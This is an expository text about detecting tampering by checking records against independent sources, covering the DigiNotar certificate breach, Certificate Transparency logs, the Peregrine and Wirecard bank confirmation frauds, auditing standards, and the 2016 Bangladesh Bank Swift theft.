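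RealmEye can also keep the timing of its scans secret. If the hypervisor knew when a scan was due, a dishonest cloud operator could warn the rootkit to restore everything to normal beforehand. In one mode, the trusted layer therefore chooses when to scan, and the hypervisor cannot tell which of its routine calls will include a scan.

Other researchers have tried to detect rootkits from hardware performance counters, which count low-level events in the processor. This avoids reading the kernel's data, but *SeqShield* (2026), a paper on detecting rootkits by their behaviour, cites earlier work in which the method raised too many false alarms to be practical.

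Qu and colleagues ran their tests on a simulator, because no commercial hardware with Arm's design was available yet, so the speed of RealmEye on a real machine is unknown. Diamorphine was also a fairly easy rootkit to detect, because it filters what the ordinary commands show but leaves the kernel's own list of processes intact. A rootkit that also removed its process from that list, much as FU did on Windows two decades earlier, would hide it from both views.

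## DigiNotar, 2011, and the public logs of website certificates

On 19 July 2011 an automatic test at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates, compared the certificates its servers had signed with the records in its back office. Some had no matching record, because an intruder had issued them. DigiNotar cancelled the ones it found but missed one for Google, which somebody used in August to intercept Google traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

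A website certificate is a file that links a site's name to an encryption key. A *certificate authority* such as DigiNotar checks that the applicant controls the site and then signs the certificate. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of authorities they trust. When someone opens a site, the browser checks that an authority on the list signed the site's certificate. Any authority on the list can normally sign for any site, so the safety of Google's users depended in part on DigiNotar, a small Dutch company. An attacker who has a false certificate for Google and the ability to redirect traffic can pose as Google and collect passwords and email, usually without setting off a warning.

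### Certificates without an office record

The security company Fox-IT investigated the break-in, first for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch government. Its final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), describes how DigiNotar normally issued certificates. Customers applied on a website, and a back-office system stored each application while staff vetted the applicant. Two people had to approve the application before a server signed the certificate. A separate hardware device held the signing keys, and an employee had to activate a key with a smartcard and a PIN before the device would use it.

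The intruder got in on 17 June through web servers running outdated software, and reached the signing servers through the office network on 1 July. The smartcards gave little protection because many of the keys were always active, so that the servers could sign regular lists of cancelled certificates. The intruder made the first 283 false certificates on 10 July and 124 more on each of 18 and 20 July, for a total of 531. They carried names such as Google, Skype, Facebook and the CIA.

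The daily test that exposed them had stopped working, and staff got it running again only on 19 July. If it had worked all along, it would probably have reported the first batch on 11 July, a week before the second.

The intruder may have been able to alter the office records too. Hoogstraaten and colleagues list the back-office system's web server and database among the machines the intruder had broken into. But the intruder evidently never added entries to match the certificates that the test found. The Berkeley intruder made the same kind of slip when he created an account without a billing address.

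### Gaps and deletions in DigiNotar's own logs

The signing software kept its logs on the servers it ran on, so the intruder could change them. The logs listed more false certificates than the certificate databases did, so the investigators concluded that somebody had deleted database records. The logs also had gaps. On the server that signed certificates for the Dutch government, logging stopped at 2:13 a.m. on 2 July and resumed eight hours later.

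The software also signed blocks of each log so that staff could detect changes. When a DigiNotar employee ran this check, only two files failed. One failed because it had no proper ending. Staff had opened the server's console on 20 July, seen it issuing false certificates and shut it down. The logs on either side of the eight-hour gap passed. Hoogstraaten and colleagues also thought it possible that the intruder had backed up the logs and databases, issued some certificates and then restored the backup, which would have removed every trace. They treated suspicious entries as inconclusive and gave no weight to their absence.

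The investigators also had no good way to match the records, because the logs gave each certificate's name but not its serial number, which an authority needs to cancel a certificate. Of the 531 false certificates in the logs, the investigators found 332 in the databases, and a user had posted one more online. That left 198 log entries with no known serial number. In a separate database of serial numbers, including deleted copies, they found 236 numbers that matched no known certificate. Of these, 203 came from the same server as the 198 log entries. The two sets probably overlap heavily, but neither showed which number belonged to which entry.

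Some of the unmatched numbers may have come from software errors or abandoned applications. But the count of 531 false certificates is a minimum, because the investigators recognised them by their conspicuous names and would have missed one for an ordinary Dutch company.

Nobody could tell DigiNotar's genuine certificates from false ones, so nearly all of them had to be withdrawn. The investigators made an exception for an authority that served payment terminals in shops, because its smartcard had reportedly been in a vault the whole time. DigiNotar had no record of when staff had inserted the other smartcards. Hoogstraaten and colleagues point out that an offline record of those times might have cleared some of the other authorities.

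### Queries from the victims' browsers

The certificate used in the attack was missing from DigiNotar's management software. Its serial number survived only in a deleted database file that Fox-IT later recovered. When staff tried to cancel the certificate on 29 August, they couldn't find it, so they made another with the same serial number and cancelled that one.

But the certificate had left traces in a different log. Many browsers check whether a certificate is still valid by sending its serial number to the authority's server, which replies "good", "revoked" or "unknown". DigiNotar's server replied "good" even for serial numbers not in its records, as the standards of the time allowed. Between 30 July and 29 August, it gave this answer for the false Google certificate 654,313 times, to 298,140 different internet addresses.

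About 95% of the addresses were in Iran. In a sample of the others, most belonged to services that hide a user's location, so the investigators concluded that the attack was aimed almost exclusively at people in Iran. The number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share one address, one person can use several, and some old browsers never sent such queries.

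Browsers sent the queries automatically, so deleting the certificate from DigiNotar's databases did not stop the queries. Anyone who had compared their serial numbers with the office records would have found the break-in much sooner. The first query about a serial number that the investigators could not match arrived on the evening of 10 July, hours after the first false certificate was issued. The first query about the Google certificate came on 30 July from an address linked to the intruder, five days before the mass interception began.

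Nobody made this comparison until Fox-IT set it up on 30 August. From 1 September, the server replied "revoked" for any serial number missing from the office records. For browsers that checked with the server, this disabled all the remaining false certificates, including those nobody had identified.

DigiNotar had known about the break-in for 40 days when it became public on 28 August. The company had called in outside security experts, and by the end of July it believed the problem was under control, even though it discovered on 28 July that someone in Iran had checked the validity of a false certificate. The public learned of the attack from a Gmail user in Iran, who posted on a support forum about a warning that Google's Chrome browser had shown. Chrome made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites, and the false one failed it. Most browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar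 within about a week, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September. If DigiNotar had told the browser makers in July, they could have acted before the interception began.

Chrome's extra check relied on information that the intruder at DigiNotar couldn't change, but it protected only Google's sites. Other site owners knew which certificates they had requested but couldn't find out which others existed for their sites.

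### Making every certificate public

The break-in prompted the development of Certificate Transparency, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Cloudflare runs a large internet network and several of the public logs the system depends on. Engineers at Google set out the design in *Certificate Transparency* (RFC 6962; Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013). *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162; Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) revised it.

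A certificate authority sends each new certificate to public logs run by several independent organisations. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with timestamps from at least two logs. Site owners or their monitoring services check the logs for certificates the owners didn't request.

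No one can tell from a log alone that an entry is missing, so the design uses checks in both directions. Browsers check that the logs have accepted the certificates they encounter, and site owners check the logs' entries against their own records. Someone with a false certificate must either log it, where the site's owner can see it, or have these browsers reject it. The owner's check is essential because the logs do not verify that a certificate is genuine. Laurie and colleagues state that detection depends on interested parties reading the logs.

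### A log with four certificates

A dishonest log operator could still remove or replace an entry later. A hash chain would expose this, but a reader would have to recompute it entry by entry, which is slow for a log with billions of certificates. The logs therefore use a *Merkle tree*, in which hashes are combined in pairs. With four certificates, C1 to C4, the tree looks like this:

```
              root
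            /      \
         h12        h34
        /   \      /   \
       h1   h2    h3   h4
       |    |     |    |
       C1   C2    C3   C4
```

The log hashes each certificate, so that *h1* = H(C1) and so on. It then hashes the results in pairs:

*h12* = H(*h1*, *h2*)  
*h34* = H(*h3*, *h4*)  
*root* = H(*h12*, *h34*)

The log signs the root together with the number of certificates. Changing any certificate changes the root. (The actual formulas also add one byte that differs between certificates and pairs, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a certificate.)

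An *inclusion proof* shows that a certificate is in the log. Suppose a reader has C3 and the signed root. The log supplies *h4* and *h12*, and the reader takes three steps:

1. Compute *h3* from C3.
2. Combine *h3* with *h4* to get *h34*.
3. Combine *h12* with *h34* and compare the result with the signed root.

If they match, C3 is in the log. The reader needed two hashes to check this, without seeing the other three certificates. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a billion certificates has about 30 hashes.

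A *consistency proof* shows that the log has only added entries since the reader last looked. Suppose the reader saved the root when the log had three certificates. *h3* had no partner then, so the root was H(*h12*, *h3*). After adding C4, the log supplies *h12*, *h3* and *h4*. The reader checks that H(*h12*, *h3*) matches the saved root and that H(*h12*, H(*h3*, *h4*)) matches the new one. Both calculations use the same *h12* and *h3*, so the first three certificates must be unchanged. If the operator had replaced C2, *h12* would be different in the new tree, and no set of hashes would produce both roots.

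### One log with two histories

These proofs do not stop a log operator from keeping two trees and showing them to different readers. Suppose an attacker has a false certificate for Google and the operator's help. The operator shows victims a tree whose third entry is the false certificate, and shows Google a tree whose third entry is an ordinary certificate for a shop.

| | Shown to a victim's browser | Shown to Google |
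|---|---|---|
| C1, C2 and C4 | the same | the same |
| C3 | false certificate for Google | certificate for a shop |
| Signed root for four certificates | root A | root B |
| Inclusion proof for C3 | valid | valid |
| Consistency with the root for C1 and C2 | valid | valid |

Google and the browser can each run every check and find nothing wrong, because Google sees no false certificate and the browser sees that the false certificate is in the log. They can discover the deception only by comparing their roots. An honest log has only one root for its first four certificates, so two different signed roots for those four prove that the log has misbehaved, and the operator cannot deny signing them. If the two readers looked at different times and have roots for different numbers of certificates, they can request a consistency proof from the log, which it cannot produce. The operator therefore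 has to keep each group of readers on its own tree indefinitely.

The 2013 specification recommended that everyone who uses the logs exchange signed roots, a practice called *gossip*, and predicted that misbehaviour would be detected promptly and publicly. It left the method to a later document. Eight years later, Laurie and colleagues still described gossip as an area of research and did not define it. They wrote that everyone has to treat each log as a trusted third party until readers have a way to compare roots.

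One difficulty is privacy, because a browser that asks a log for an inclusion proof reveals which site its user is visiting. Laurie, Langley and Kasper suggested that browsers could ask a trusted intermediary instead, or request proofs for a batch of certificates at once. Requiring timestamps from two logs makes an attack harder, because the attacker then needs both operators to cooperate. This protection is weaker if the same organisation runs both logs or one intruder breaks into both.

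### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

The design had an unplanned test in September 2025. Cloudflare runs a free service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses of websites for millions of devices. Anyone who impersonated it could see which sites people looked up and send them to the wrong ones. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission.

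Fina told Cloudflare that it had made the certificates for internal tests and had entered the wrong addresses. The details fit this explanation. One certificate named a fictitious company, "TEST D.D.", and most of the website names on the certificates did not exist. Fina cancelled five of the twelve within an hour of their becoming valid and another four within six weeks. Three were still valid on 3 September, when Zhang (2025) described the certificates in *Incident Report* on a public mailing list.

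The certificates had been in the public logs all along, the first of them for more than 18 months. Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, since it operates logs itself and runs a service that alerts customers to unexpected certificates. Cloudflare gave three reasons why it missed them:

- Its alert system did not cover certificates for numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1.
- It had not built adequate filters, and it had too many names and certificates for staff to review every alert by hand.
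- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its domains.

Cloudflare was slow to act even on direct warnings. Somebody posted about the certificates on Hacker News, a technology forum, on 1 September. Cloudflare received a private report through its vulnerability programme on each of the next two days, but misjudged both. Its staff noticed the problem on a mailing list on the morning of 3 September and declared an incident about an hour later. Fina cancelled the last certificates early the next day.

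The public logs were much more useful than DigiNotar's records once somebody checked them. Cloudflare had a first list of nine certificates 15 minutes after declaring the incident, and soon had all twelve. It also searched the logs for other certificates in its name and found no more that it had not authorised. At DigiNotar, a year of investigation could not establish how many false certificates existed. Yet DigiNotar found some of them within nine days, because a program compared two of its records every day and caught them even though the test had been broken. The entries for 1.1.1.1 went unnoticed in the public logs for a year and a half because Cloudflare had no working alarm for them.

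The noisy alerts resemble the false differences that Linebacker produced when it looked for rootkits. A large company that constantly renews certificates for many names gets a large number of harmless alerts, and it could remove most of them by automatically comparing them with its own list of requests. Matching is easier than for hidden files, because the company can record the serial number of each certificate it receives.

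Cloudflare considered it lucky that the certificates were in the logs. Microsoft trusted Fina as a certificate authority, but Chrome, Mozilla, Apple and Android did not. Most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 do not require log timestamps, so an unlogged certificate would have worked on some Windows machines, and Cloudflare might never have learned of it.

There is no evidence that anyone misused the certificates. To do so, an attacker would have needed the matching private keys and a way to intercept traffic on its way to 1.1.1.1. Fina said that the keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them, though Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had diverted traffic by changing internet routes, but it has no reliable way to detect an attacker who already sits between a user and its servers.

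### The log system in 2026

The search service *Certificate Transparency Search*, from ctlogs.dev, now counts 84 active logs and 115 that are archived or read-only. Together they hold 127.4 billion entries for 30.1 billion certificates. No one can read more than a tiny part of this, so nearly all site owners depend on monitoring services and the quality of their alerts.

Chrome has closed part of the gap that worried Cloudflare. DigiCert, another certificate authority, says authorities previously had to log only certificates meant for use in a browser. Chrome's rules required them to log all their website-type certificates by 15 June 2026. But the rule binds only authorities that want Chrome to trust them, so it would not have applied to Fina, which Chrome did not trust in 2025.

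Cost has been another concern, because the system needs several independent organisations to run logs. A newer design, Static CT, is simpler and cheaper. The first Static CT log costs about $10,000 a year to run, according to Feisty Duck, a web security publisher. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, decided to keep only Static CT logs. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, announced that Let's Encrypt would stop adding to its older logs in November 2025 and shut them down at the end of February 2026.

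The newer logs also publish certificates faster. *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, a notice to log operators, gives operators at most one minute to add a certificate after promising to do so. Valsorda (2026), in *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th*, reported that one log was overloaded in August 2026 when traffic rose sharply, and rejected most submissions for half an hour. The log still met the one-minute limit for every certificate it accepted.

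Chrome required each certificate to have at least one timestamp from an older log, partly because the new logs' software was relatively untested and several logs might fail at the same time (DeBlasio, 2025, *Discussion*). In November 2025 Chrome began discussing whether to drop this requirement. Dropping it would make the system cheaper to run, but a certificate's two timestamps could then come from logs with the same software fault.

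*Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* (Ristić, 2026) describes Merkle Tree Certificates, which combine the certificate and the log in one system. Google plans to have them in production by about the end of 2027. Cloudflare is applying to become a certificate authority (*Building a certificate authority for the whole Internet*, 2026) and intends to issue these certificates. It would then issue certificates, operate logs and run a monitoring service, so an intruder or a fault inside one company could affect all three. Site owners who use its certificates would do well to have a different company watch the logs.

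## Forged bank statements at Peregrine Financial and Wirecard

An auditor usually can't look up a company's bank balance the way anyone can read the public certificate logs. In a *bank confirmation*, an auditor or regulator instead asks the bank directly what it holds for a company and compares the answer with the company's books. The bank's records are independent of the company because the company cannot edit them. But someone at the company may be able to intercept the request and the reply, as the owner of Peregrine Financial Group, an American futures broker, did for years.

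### From the auditor to the bank and back

A confirmation on paper has five steps:

1. The auditor chooses an account from the company's books.
2. The company authorises the bank to disclose the balance.
3. The auditor sends the bank a form, at an address the auditor has checked independently.
4. A bank employee fills in the balance, signs the form and returns it directly to the auditor.
5. The auditor compares the balance with the books.

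The two figures often differ even at an honest company. Suppose the books show $10.0 million on 30 June and the bank reports $9.8 million. That afternoon the company recorded a $0.3 million deposit that has not yet reached the bank, and a supplier has not yet cashed a $0.1 million cheque. Adding the deposit to the bank's figure and subtracting the cheque gives $10.0 million, so the records agree. The auditor can check both items against the bank's records for the following days.

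Because the auditor starts from the company's books, a confirmation can show that an account holds less than the company claims, but it won't reveal an account the company left out.

### A post office box in Cedar Falls

Peregrine held deposits from customers who traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date. The law required Peregrine to keep this money separate from its own. Russell Wasendorf, its founder and chief executive, claimed to have more than half of the customers' money in an account in Cedar Falls, Iowa, at a bank that had become part of U.S. Bank. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a federal agency, supervised the firm along with the National Futures Association (NFA), the futures industry's own regulator, which did the regular audits.

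The US District Court for the Northern District of Iowa set out the undisputed facts in *US Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. US Bank, NA*, a lawsuit over the bank's handling of the account. Wasendorf rented P.O. Box 706 in Cedar Falls and made it look like the bank's address. Early on, he apparently sent the regulators a forged bank statement with that address on it. When they later wrote to the bank to confirm the balance, their letters went to him. He altered bank documents with Photoshop, printed them on an inkjet printer and sent them back as the bank's reply.

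He also restricted who could see the real figures. Fox (2012), in slides for the electronic confirmation service Confirmation.com, reports that he ordered staff inside Peregrine to send all U.S. Bank statements directly to him. In January 2008 he told the bank not to allow any balance confirmations on the account, and in October 2009 he asked it to send all inquiries to two named employees. He repeatedly asked the bank to tell him if anyone had questions about the account. One of the two employees testified that he was more insistent about this than other clients, but she never asked him why.

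In *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth* (2012), the NFA's president told the Senate about forged bank statements, confirmations, deposit slips, cashier's cheques and print-outs of the bank's online balance reports. Peregrine's ledgers and its daily and monthly reconciliations were also false, because staff had based them on the forged bank documents. An employee who compared the ledger with the bank statement would have found that they agreed, because both figures came from Wasendorf.

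Peregrine's outside auditor, who practised alone, sent her own confirmation request. According to the CFTC (2013), she let Peregrine's accounting staff prepare the form and the envelope, then posted the form to Wasendorf's post office box. He returned it with a forged signature. The CFTC permanently barred her from practising before it, partly because she failed to notice that Wasendorf alone controlled the account and the reporting on it.

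The post office box was less suspicious than it now seems because, as Roth pointed out, banks receive so many confirmation requests that they often use such boxes for them. But the NFA had taken the address from a forged letter supposedly from the bank. The NFA might have exposed the scheme by looking it up in a source that Peregrine had not supplied, or by calling the branch.

### The true balance arrives by email

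The NFA received the true balance more than a year before the fraud ended. On 13 May 2011, Peregrine's compliance officer, who did not know about the fraud, asked the bank to answer the NFA's request. A bank employee emailed the NFA a completed form showing a balance of $7,181,336.36. Peregrine had been reporting more than $200 million.

Wasendorf found out, told the employee that there had been a mistake, and got a copy of the form from her. On the next business day he sent the NFA a "corrected" version with her forged signature and a balance of $218,650,550.96. The NFA accepted it without investigating further.

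The regulator now had two forms for the same account that differed by about $211 million, more than a deposit in transit could plausibly explain. The NFA later hired a consultancy, Berkeley Research Group, to find out what had gone wrong. Attain Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* (2013), a futures firm's commentary on the resulting report, says the supervisor of the 2011 audit never compared the bank's figure with Peregrine's documents. The junior auditor who handled the forms accepted the corrected copy and assumed the supervisor would deal with it. Of the 23 NFA staff who had audited Peregrine since 1995, 18 had come straight from college.

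The National Futures Association (2013) emphasised a more favourable finding from the same report, that its staff had carried out the audits competently overall and completed the required steps. Both findings can be true, because an auditor could obtain and file a confirmation as required without asking why the bank had apparently revised its figure by $211 million over a weekend. Calling the employee who had sent the first form would probably have resolved the discrepancy.

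By then most of the money was already gone. The difference between the two forms was close to the $215.5 million that Wasendorf later admitted to embezzling. Stopping him in May 2011 would therefore have recovered little for existing customers, but it would have protected people who deposited money over the next fourteen months.

The bank may have had an even earlier chance to notice. In its *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013), the CFTC alleged that a bank employee had reviewed a Peregrine financial statement from August 2004 that listed about $90 million in the account. The actual balance never exceeded $54 million, and the employee admitted that the $90 million figure was "high". Peregrine was the bank's customer, and auditing it was not her job. As with the telephone bills in the Berkeley case, the organisation that had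 the evidence had no particular reason to compare it with anything.

### Electronic confirmation in July 2012

The NFA began another audit in mid-June 2012 and told Peregrine it was switching to electronic confirmation. In such a service, the auditor enters the account details on a website, the client authorises the request, and the bank replies through the same site. Wasendorf could delay or refuse authorisation, which would have looked suspicious, but he could no longer answer in the bank's place.

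He gave the authorisation on Sunday 8 July. The next day he attempted suicide, leaving a signed statement that described the thefts and forgeries. When the NFA heard of the attempt, it sent Peregrine's staff to the bank and had the branch manager join a conference call. The manager said that the account held about $5 million and that the balances on the written confirmations the NFA had relied on in its 2010 and 2011 audits were inflated.

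| Date | How the figure reached the NFA | Reported balance | Actual balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2011 | email from the bank | $7.2 million | $7.2 million |
| 16 May 2011 | "corrected" form from Wasendorf | $218.7 million | about $7.2 million |
| early July 2012 | Peregrine's own report | more than $220 million | about $5.1 million |
| 9 July 2012 | telephone call with the branch manager | about $5 million | about $5.1 million |

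The NFA was checking the same account at the same bank each time. It got a false figure when the answer came through Wasendorf or his firm, and an accurate one when the answer came directly from the bank. The bank's own record had been accurate throughout, and Wasendorf could not alter it.

Peregrine filed for bankruptcy on 10 July. Wasendorf pleaded guilty in September to embezzling from more than 13,000 customers over twenty years, and the court sentenced him to fifty years in prison. The CFTC counts more victims in its complaint, over 24,000, and alleges that they lost most of the money they had invested with the firm.

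The NFA's chairman credited its auditors with uncovering the fraud. Attain Alternatives disagrees, arguing that outsiders forced the NFA to adopt electronic confirmation. It cites an NFA director, who told the consultants that Bank of America had stopped accepting paper confirmations after 2008. The NFA's insistence on Wasendorf's authorisation does seem to have ended the fraud, but the NFA had not designed the change to catch him. It might have caught him years earlier if it had used electronic confirmation for every bank as soon as one large bank required it.

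### Comparing the balances every day

Brokers already had to report to the NFA each day how much customer money they held. After the Peregrine fraud, the NFA and CME Group, which runs several futures exchanges, also required brokers to instruct their banks to report the balances. The CFTC's *Enhancing Protections Afforded Customers and Customer Funds Held by Futures Commission Merchants* (2013) explains that a computer program compares the two sets of figures and immediately flags any material discrepancy. Small differences are normal because some deposits and withdrawals are still in transit.

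The comparisons began in February 2013 and covered more than 2,000 bank accounts, according to *NFA Ousts AlphaMetrix 360 Due to Financial Woes, Monitoring System in Question* (Finberg, 2013). An outside company, AlphaMetrix360, collected the banks' figures at first, but its parent company soon ran into financial trouble, and CME Group took over the work in October. The regulators said they had been preparing to do it themselves. Any company that relays figures from banks to regulators needs to be trustworthy too.

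A false balance that survived annual audits for years would now probably trigger an alert within a day or so. A dishonest broker would also have to deceive the regulators every day, through a channel it doesn't control. The comparison, like DigiNotar's daily test of its certificates, doesn't depend on a junior employee noticing that something is wrong.

Comparing brokers' reports with bank balances leaves some gaps. The banks report balances at the end of the day, so money that leaves an account in the morning and returns in the afternoon would not show up. A bank balance also shows what a broker holds but not what it owes its customers. If a broker diverted a deposit into an undisclosed account and never recorded it, its report could still match the banks' figures. Attain Alternatives asked why the regulators were not also reviewing payments out of customer accounts, which would have revealed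 that Wasendorf was spending the money on his other businesses and his divorce.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard was a German payments company in the DAX, the index of the country's largest listed firms. It said that partner companies processed card payments for it where it lacked a licence, and that much of the money it earned this way was in accounts that a trustee managed in Asia. The trustee therefore stood between the banks and Wirecard's auditor, EY.

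The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that from 2016 to 2018 EY had not obtained confirmations directly from the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. Wirecard had appointed the trustee, but what he supplied could look like independent evidence because he was formally a third party.

Wirecard's supervisory board hired another accounting firm, KPMG, for a special audit after newspaper reports questioned the company's accounts. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether the reported revenue from the partner companies for 2016 to 2018 was real, and that it lacked adequate bank records to trace about €1 billion in payments to the trustee's accounts. The findings showed that nobody had produced reliable evidence of the money, though they did not prove it was missing.

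By then the money was supposedly at two banks in the Philippines, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands. Both said in June that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents describing the accounts were false. Wirecard announced on 18 June that EY lacked sufficient evidence that €1.9 billion, about a quarter of Wirecard's total assets, existed. Four days later it said the money probably did not exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency.

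Peregrine had a real account with too little money in it, while the Philippine banks had no account of the kind Wirecard claimed. Wirecard was also much larger, and a big international firm audited it. Yet both companies passed audits for years with evidence that had come through the company or somebody it had chosen, and both were exposed by answers from the banks themselves. Peregrine is better evidence that the result depended on how the information reached the people checking it, because the NFA got both true and false answers about the same account.

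### How often reconciliation finds fraud

Fraud statistics make comparing records look like a minor method of detection. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about cases they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their employers, in 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of them, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026), and more than half of the tips came from employees.

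CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* reports that tips were almost three times as likely to uncover a fraud as internal audit, the second most common method. That puts internal audit at about 15%, and account reconciliation, external audit and automated monitoring must each have found a smaller share.

These figures are poor evidence of how well reconciliation prevents fraud. Suppose 100 employees could steal in a way that a monthly reconciliation would expose. Ninety realise this and don't try, and the other ten try and get caught. Another ninety employees take bribes from suppliers and are reported by colleagues. The bribes leave the books and the bank statements in agreement, so reconciliation can't expose them. Reconciliation would have found only 10% of the detected frauds, but it would also have prevented ninety thefts that never appear in the statistics.

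The survey also leaves out undiscovered frauds and probably misses many small ones. If a reconciliation exposes a missing payment the next morning, the employer may dismiss the thief without calling in a fraud examiner. The typical case in the survey had lasted twelve months, which suggests that the survey includes relatively few frauds caught this quickly.

Recording only one method of detection for each case can hide the role of another. The NFA learned of Wasendorf's fraud after he had confessed in writing, so an examiner could reasonably classify the case as a confession. But he confessed a day after authorising the bank to answer the NFA, when he sensed that the fraud was about to come out. The fraud ended because the NFA was about to compare his statements with the bank's records.

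A low share is not evidence of deterrence either, since a useless control would also find few frauds. ACFE reports that organisations with anti-fraud controls have lower losses and detect fraud sooner. This is somewhat better evidence, but organisations with more controls may also have better managers or more staff to divide the work among. A stronger test would compare similar organisations before and after only some of them introduced a particular reconciliation.

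Tips also depend on somebody knowing or suspecting something. Berkeley Research Group found that no customer complained about Wasendorf's fraud and no whistleblower came forward. He had kept the evidence from his staff and family, and customers received statements that looked normal. In a case like this, comparing records may be the only practical way to detect the fraud.

### What American auditors must now do about cash

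AS 2310 is the confirmation standard of the PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. According to the PCAOB, the previous version was more than 30 years old and had changed little since 2003. The new version applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

The old standard required auditors to confirm money that customers owed the company, but not its cash. Under the new standard (PCAOB, 2023), auditors should confirm cash held by third parties or obtain reliable evidence by directly accessing information that a knowledgeable outside source maintains, such as the balance in the bank's own online system. A print-out from the client would be a poor substitute, since Wasendorf forged print-outs too.

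The auditor must also keep control of the confirmation process. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*, a law firm's summary, says this means selecting the items to confirm, sending the requests and receiving the replies. Peregrine's auditor mailed the request herself but let the client decide where it went. The rule addresses a recurring problem. A notice from the SEC, the agency that oversees the PCAOB, mentions enforcement cases against auditors who failed to keep control of confirmations.

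Auditors can no longer rely solely on *negative confirmations*, which are requests that the recipient reply only if the stated figure is wrong. Because silence counts as agreement, a fraudster who intercepts such a letter doesn't need to forge a reply. When a bank does not answer an ordinary request, the standard directs the auditor to look for other evidence.

The rules treat electronic services separately because these services also handle the request and the reply. The auditor has to assess whether the service's controls prevent anyone from intercepting or altering messages, and whether the client could override those controls. These rules would not have governed the audits of Peregrine, a private firm, or Wirecard, which was listed in Germany, but they address the weakness both exploited. They still depend on the bank's own records, which may be wrong if an intruder has altered payment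 messages inside the bank.

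## Altered payment records at Bangladesh Bank, 2016

In February 2016 thieves sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 orders to pay about $951 million from an account held by Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. The New York Fed paid five of them, worth $101 million. A bank in Sri Lanka returned $20 million, but $81 million reached the Philippines, and most of it disappeared through casinos. The thieves had also altered Bangladesh Bank's own records of the orders. Accurate records existed outside Bangladesh, but staff in Dhaka did not see any of them for a day and a half.

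### The records of one payment

Bangladesh Bank sends its orders over Swift, a network that more than 11,000 financial institutions use to exchange payment messages. Swift carries only the messages, and the money moves when banks change their ledgers. A payment of $30 million to a customer in Manila goes through five steps:

1. An operator in Dhaka logs in to the bank's Swift system and sends the order.
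2. Swift checks that the message is authentic, delivers it to New York and keeps a copy.
3. The New York Fed deducts $30 million from Bangladesh Bank's account and passes it to an American bank where the Manila bank has an account.
4. The Manila bank adds the money to its customer's account.
5. The Fed sends a confirmation of the deduction back over Swift. The system in Dhaka stores it in a database and prints it.

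| Record | Kept by | Could the thieves alter it? | Condition after the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message database | Bangladesh Bank | yes | confirmations missing |
| Printed confirmations | Bangladesh Bank | yes | nothing printed for more than a day |
| Copies of the messages | Swift | no | intact |
| Ledger of the New York account | New York Fed | no | intact |
| Ledger of the receiving accounts | Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), Manila | not from Dhaka | showed the money arriving |

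One program produced both the database and the printouts, so they were not independent records. According to an FBI affidavit that the US Department of Justice released in 2018, the Swift software in Dhaka printed each incoming message and entered its details in the database. Anyone who controlled the machine running that software could falsify both, as with the two accounting programs at Berkeley.

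The outside records were accurate, but they alone did not reveal the fraud. The thieves had stolen an operator's credentials, so Swift and the Fed both recorded the false orders as authentic orders from Bangladesh Bank. Only Bangladesh Bank knew which payments its staff had approved. To find the false orders, somebody had to check each payment in Swift's or the Fed's record against a list of approved payments.

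### What the malware did

BAE Systems' *Two bytes to $951m* (2016) analyses malicious programs that somebody in Bangladesh had uploaded to a public malware collection. The company believed they came from this theft. The main program watched the bank's Swift messages for particular payments, deleted the matching entries from the local database, and changed the balances in account statements to hide the missing money. It could also replace the Fed's confirmations with doctored copies before they reached the printer. It was set to run until 6 a.m. on Saturday 6 February, about a day and a half after the thieves sent the orders.

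Staff found the printer tray empty on Friday morning, according to a police complaint by Zubair Bin Huda, the official on duty (Insurance Journal, 2016). If the doctored copies had printed as designed, staff would have found a normal-looking stack of paper. Confirmations normally printed overnight, so the empty tray was a clue that something was wrong. But the printer had failed before, and Huda took this for another ordinary fault.

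### From Thursday evening to Tuesday morning

The times below are in Dhaka time, eleven hours ahead of New York in winter and two hours behind Manila. They come mainly from a Reuters investigation by Das and Spicer and from the central bank's lawsuits against RCBC. A New York judge summarised the bank's allegations in *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (Masley, 2022) and quoted the times of the first orders in a second decision (Masley, 2023).

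| Time in Dhaka | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 4 February, 8:36 p.m. | The thieves log in to the bank's Swift system. |
| 8:55 to 10:30 p.m. | They send the orders. The Fed rejects nearly all of them because routing details are missing. |
| 11:30 p.m. to 1 a.m. | They add the details and send the orders again. The Fed pays $81 million to four accounts at RCBC. |
| Friday 5 February, about 4 a.m. | The Fed asks Dhaka about 12 of the orders. |
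| 10:30 a.m. | Huda finds the printer tray empty. |
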